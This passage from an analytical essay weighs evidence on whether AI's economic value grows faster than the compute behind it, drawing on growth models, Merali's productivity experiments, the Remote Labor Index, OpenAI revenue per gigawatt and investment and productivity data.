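Past automation has looked more like the middle case in the table. Barak notes that over the last 80 years the automated share of tasks has grown slowly and steadily, by percentage points. But nobody knows whether the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for a long time, such as running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In their model, if 5% of tasks could never be automated, unlimited productivity in the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold,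 and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve.

They also simulate the whole process, including the automation of research. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, American incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth, and annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need a person. These numbers come from a preliminary draft from March 2026. Charles Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), raise the fast case to 13% growth in 2040.

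In both scenarios, output grows super-exponentially over the next few decades because the growth rate keeps rising. Jones and Tonetti disagree with the optimists mainly about speed. In their slower scenario, the acceleration is so gentle that most people would hardly notice it.

The simulations rest on some shaky data. To find out how quickly firms have automated, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they describe as "heroic". When they halve its estimates, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve in American business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

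Other critics think the model misses what is new about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that it treats all ideas alike, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow quickly, and doesn't let firms aim research at the worst bottlenecks, though they would have every incentive to. Coey admits that adding these features is much harder than suggesting them. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects earlier automation and growth of at least 30% by 2040.

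All of these models measure GDP, but Altman's "socioeconomic value" is broader. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research might give the average person several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more than its effect on growth. But Kording notes a bottleneck here too, since new cures need human trials, which won't speed up just because the hypotheses improve.

### Limits to intelligence itself

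Higher intelligence might also stop adding economic value because there is little left for it to improve. The economist Noah Smith discusses several versions of this idea in a 2026 essay on his blog Noahpinion. François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI, calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere.

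The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in many fields, people are already close to the limit set by irreducible error, the random part of an outcome that no forecaster can predict. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, for example. Smith adds that in chaotic systems, a tiny error in measuring the present becomes an enormous error in predicting the future.

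These limits must differ a great deal between fields. Smith mentions that AI recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years, so there was clearly room to exceed human ability in mathematics. He also observes that jobs and productivity have changed little so far. That is equally consistent with bottlenecks delaying the gains and with higher intelligence having limited value in most work.

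Kording and Marinescu offer some evidence from people, reporting that among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises. But pay depends on much more than ability, and comparisons between people are weak evidence of what AI could do beyond the human range.

Smith answers that AI could transform the economy even if it never becomes much smarter than people. Companies can build more of it whenever they like, whereas the supply of human minds depends on birth rates. AI can also handle far more data than a person, and much faster. He imagines a rare-earth refinery where sensors and smart glasses record everything the workers do. AI could then suggest hundreds of small improvements like those Chinese refiners spent four decades working out. More speculatively, he thinks AI might exploit patterns in nature too complicated for anyone to understand or explain.

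If Smith is right, heavy investment in chips and data centres could be very profitable. But much of the profit would come from running more copies of AI at a given level of intelligence, which is closer to Altman's second observation than to his third. Smith's argument works even if higher intelligence adds very little value.

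## What do measurements of AI's value show so far?

If Altman is right, the elasticity of value with respect to resources should rise as resources grow. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has come closest to measuring that elasticity. In two randomised experiments, he gave professionals one of 13 language models or no model, and examined how their work changed with the amount of compute behind the model. He filed his plans for both experiments in a public registry beforehand.

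### Professionals with larger and smaller models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an experiment in which 300 translators did 1,800 short tasks in total, from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They earned a flat fee plus a bonus for each translation that three experienced colleagues graded at 6 or more out of 7, so their earnings per minute reflect both speed and quality. Translators with an AI model took about seven minutes per task, compared with ten for those without one. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time by 12.3%, raised grades by a quarter of a point and raised earnings per minute by 16.1%.

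A year later, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on longer tasks, such as revising a financial report or making slides. These took about 26 minutes on average, and a tenfold increase in compute cut the time by only 6.3%.

Both results convert easily into elasticities. The translators' earnings per minute grew by a factor of 1.161 per tenfold step. In the later experiment each task took 0.937 times as long, so people could do 1/0.937, or 1.067, times as many in an hour. The elasticity is the base-ten logarithm of the factor:

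log₁₀ 1.161 ≈ 0.06 for the translators

log₁₀ 1.067 ≈ 0.03 for the consultants, analysts and managers

Both are far below the threshold of 1. At the translators' rate, doubling what a person earns per minute would take about 44,000 times the compute. At the other group's rate, doubling their output would take about 45 billion times as much.

These averages don't show whether the elasticity was rising. Merali fitted a straight line to the translators' earnings, so each step adds the same 19 cents a minute, and the percentage gain shrinks as earnings grow. For the later experiment, he related the logarithm of time to the logarithm of compute, which assumes a constant elasticity. Neither method could have revealed a curve that bends upwards, and 13 models would be a small sample for fitting one.

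In the experiments, access to a model mattered much more than the model's size. In the later experiment, access to any model raised earnings per minute by 81% before bonuses and by 146% with bonuses.

More surprisingly, the quality of the work people did with the models in the later experiment stayed flat from one generation to the next, even though the models' output improved with compute when they worked alone. Merali concludes that people settle for work that is good enough and so limit what they gain from a better model. The pay scheme doesn't easily explain this. A grade of 5 out of 7 doubled the fee, and the average grade with AI was only 3.91, so people could have earned more by doing better work. The translators' grades did improve with compute, which suggests that the limit depends on the job.

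The experiments leave out most of the ways value could accelerate, so they don't refute Altman's claim. The tasks were fixed in advance, and the time saved on a 26-minute task can't be worth more than 26 minutes of someone's work. A steep rise would have to come from new uses, from people who had not used AI before, or from work that AI does unaided, none of which Merali counted.

The participants also used models that are now old, through a text chat with few tools. Merali warns that this setup may understate what AI can do in tasks with many steps. AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute in analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 a minute in tasks that required other software, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

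### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures work that AI does without a human partner. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 in a paper of the same name. It contains 240 projects for which clients had paid freelancers over $140,000 in total. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

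This index is closer to economic value than a test score because someone was willing to pay for every project. An agent gets no credit for a design that is nearly right or a video with its sound missing. A higher share on the index therefore means more finished work that a client would accept, which even a large gain on an exam doesn't guarantee.

The index is still a count of projects, so a small job counts as much as a large one. The old price of a job would also be a poor measure of its value once AI can do the work. If an agent can make a $500 animation for $5, the client saves $495, and competition will soon push the price down. People who would never have paid $500 may then order animations too, and the index leaves those out. Even the best agent fails more often than it succeeds, so a client has to check everything it delivers.

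The shape of the curve depends on whether one looks at the share of projects AI can do or the share left to people. The share AI can do rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but it can't rise even 2.5-fold from here, because it stops at 100%. The share left to people fell from 97.5% to 58.7%. In Benjamin Jones's bottleneck model, that would raise the ceiling on productivity from 1.03 to 1.7, a modest gain. His model applies to tasks that depend on one another, and these projects are separate, so neither calculation gives their actual value. The scores are also published by date, without the amount of compute used, so they can't be used to calculate an elasticity with respect to compute.

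### Revenue per gigawatt

Revenue at least measures what people pay. Friar's post for OpenAI reported that revenue and compute had grown together. It gives absolute figures for both, measuring compute by the electrical power of the data centres.

| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualised revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per gigawatt ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
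| 2025 | 1.9 | 20 | 10.5 |

Revenue per gigawatt barely changed as compute grew, though it would rise if the elasticity were above 1. The implied elasticity is 1 from 2023 to 2024 and 1.04 from 2024 to 2025. The increase is in the direction Altman predicts, but rounding alone could have produced it.

Measuring compute in gigawatts also understates its growth, because newer chips do more calculations with the same power. If chips did twice as many calculations per watt by the end of the period, compute rose 19-fold instead of 9.5-fold, and the elasticity falls to about 0.78.

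Investors use the same ratio. In the interview covered in Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, the host Chamath Palihapitiya puts OpenAI's revenue at about $10 billion a year per gigawatt, and Friar does not correct him. A gigawatt costs about $50 billion to build, according to the same interview. Spread over five years, that cost is also about $10 billion a year, so the revenue would leave nothing for electricity, staff or profit.

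More recent estimates are far higher. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dylan Patel* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid everyone else for compute because they make more money from it. According to a Chinese summary by 许, *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, he says compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic earns about $50 million per megawatt and is heading for $100 million. The $50 million figure equals $50 billion per gigawatt, five times OpenAI's ratio in the table.

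If revenue per megawatt has risen that much while compute kept growing, the recent elasticity is well above 1. This is the best evidence so far for something like Altman's curve, but a shortage of compute could produce the same numbers. When capacity is scarce, a developer can reserve it for the customers who pay most, which raises its average revenue per megawatt even if its models don't improve. Patel himself describes a severe shortage. Companies that once leased out capacity for about $13 million per megawatt now ask $25 million to $50 million, so much of the extra revenue may go to the owners of data centres.

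He also says the laboratories are using a growing share of their compute for their own research. A figure for revenue per megawatt therefore depends heavily on whether it includes the compute used for research.

### Investment and Altman's account of it

Companies are investing far more than AI developers' current revenue would support. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026 Fortune reported their plans for the year: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025. Spread over five years, that single year's spending comes to $148 billion annually, not counting the cost of power. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about a seventh of that.

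The comparison is a little unfair to the investors, since some of this money goes into warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and the four companies also use AI to sell their own advertising and software. But the investors are clearly betting on future revenue, and increasingly with borrowed money. Patel expects AI investment worldwide to total about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029, with over $5 trillion of it from lenders.

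In late 2025, Altman had a testy exchange about OpenAI's promise to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing when its reported revenue was $13 billion a year (Fortune, 2025). He answered that revenue was well above that figure and hinted that it might reach $100 billion in 2027. Growing from $20 billion to $100 billion in two years would require revenue to increase about 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's revenue had just tripled, so even his optimistic forecast did not require growth to accelerate.

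In July 2026 Altman spoke more frankly about that period on the podcast Invest Like The Best. According to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙's Chinese translation of the transcript, the great worry at the start of 2025 was whether companies buying so much compute would see enough revenue and demand. OpenAI hedged by starting consumer and media products that could use the chips if sales grew slowly. Altman now finds that worry absurd because revenue across the industry has risen so steeply. He thinks OpenAI should have bought more compute, and in another interview that month he said it had "badly undershot", according to Podcast Alpha's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (2026).

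Altman published *Three Observations* in February 2025, during the period he describes. In it, he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop, while OpenAI was preparing for revenue that might not keep up. The steep growth since then counts in his favour as a forecaster. But if that growth surprised him, he can't have based the third observation on OpenAI's sales figures.

OpenAI's growth may also have been less steady than the industry's. According to Roytburg (2026) in Fortune, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that slowing user growth had led the company to miss revenue goals, and that its finance chief had grown nervous about how much compute Altman wanted. A company can miss its targets even in a booming market, especially if customers are moving to a rival.

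Altman spoke about the value of compute again in October, when John Collison of the payments company Stripe interviewed him for Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that demand for capable models at a low price "only goes one way". In the longer excerpts translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), Altman recalls that a few years ago, spending more than a dollar of compute on a single problem hardly helped. OpenAI has now spent about $10 million on a single proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

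This is a real example of the hopeful threshold from the LessWrong post on Ord's essays, where a very expensive query solves a problem that a cheap one can't. Revenue doesn't measure this kind of value, because a theorem can be important to science without earning anything. The proof is evidence that more compute can open up new uses, but nobody has put a price on it, so it doesn't establish that those uses are worth more than they cost.

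In the same interview, Altman says he expects OpenAI to become about ten times more efficient each year at turning compute into value, and bets that it could repeat the proof a year later for a hundredth of the cost. Such gains would be a strong reason to keep investing, but they would make the elasticity even harder to measure, since value would rise tenfold a year with no increase in compute. Because OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt was almost flat until the end of 2025, any such gains before then must have gone mostly to its customers.

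### Why revenue over time can't isolate intelligence

A chart of AI revenue over time can't by itself show whether Altman's claim is true, because other things that affect revenue change over the same years. If resources grow by the same factor every year, each year adds the same number of steps in intelligence, so a super-exponential rise in revenue over time would look like a super-exponential rise with intelligence, even if those other changes caused it.

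A developer's revenue could triple in a year for several reasons. It might have twice as many users, each paying 50% more, without any improvement in its models. Its prices might have fallen to a tenth while customers used thirty times as much. It might have released a new product built on an existing model, such as a coding agent. Or a better model might have opened up a new market, which is the only one of these cases that fits the third observation.

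Falling prices can also hide a rise in value, because revenue grows only if use rises faster than prices fall. Altman repeated his figure of a tenfold yearly fall to The Times, in an interview covered by The AI Corner. MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation* accepts that people may use far more AI in future, but finds it much harder to predict what they will pay for it. It cites Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, as a warning. Investors hoped that cheaper sequencing would increase use enough for sales to grow, but the newsletter expects Illumina's revenue to be basically flat from 2021 to 2026.

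Cause and effect may also run the other way, as Ord suspects, with higher revenue paying for more compute. To separate these influences, a developer would have to offer models of different sizes to similar customers on the same day and at the same price, then record what they bought and what they gained. Merali's experiments do this on a small scale, and OpenAI or Anthropic could do it with millions of users.

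### Productivity in the wider economy

Productivity statistics avoid some of these problems because they cover the whole economy and don't depend on what AI companies charge. They show no sharp change up to late 2025. US output per hour outside farming rose 1.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, compared with an average of about 2.1% a year since 1947. These figures predate the strongest models of 2026.

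A real effect could easily be too small to notice. From the translators' results, Merali estimated what AI might do with models trained on roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest in his experiment. Such models would raise the average labour saving on suitable tasks from about 40% to 61%. Suitable tasks make up 19.9% of the economy by the estimate he uses, and labour accounts for 57% of their cost, so the total gain is

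0.199 × 0.57 × 0.61 ≈ 6.9%

over ten years. This is less than 0.7% a year, and US productivity growth often varies by more than that for unrelated reasons. His later experiment led him to a much higher estimate of about 20% over a decade, or 1.8% a year. That would nearly double the usual rate of growth, and economists could hardly miss it for long.

Slow adoption may be delaying the gains. In an August 2026 interview with David Senra, presented in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), Altman admits that he expected GPT-4 to transform the software industry quickly in 2023 and underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. He still handles his email by hand, copying and pasting as he has for twenty years, although his company sells an agent that could help. If firms take several years to reorganise around a new model, this year's productivity figures partly reflect models from 2023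 and 2024 and don't yet include most of the value of today's models.
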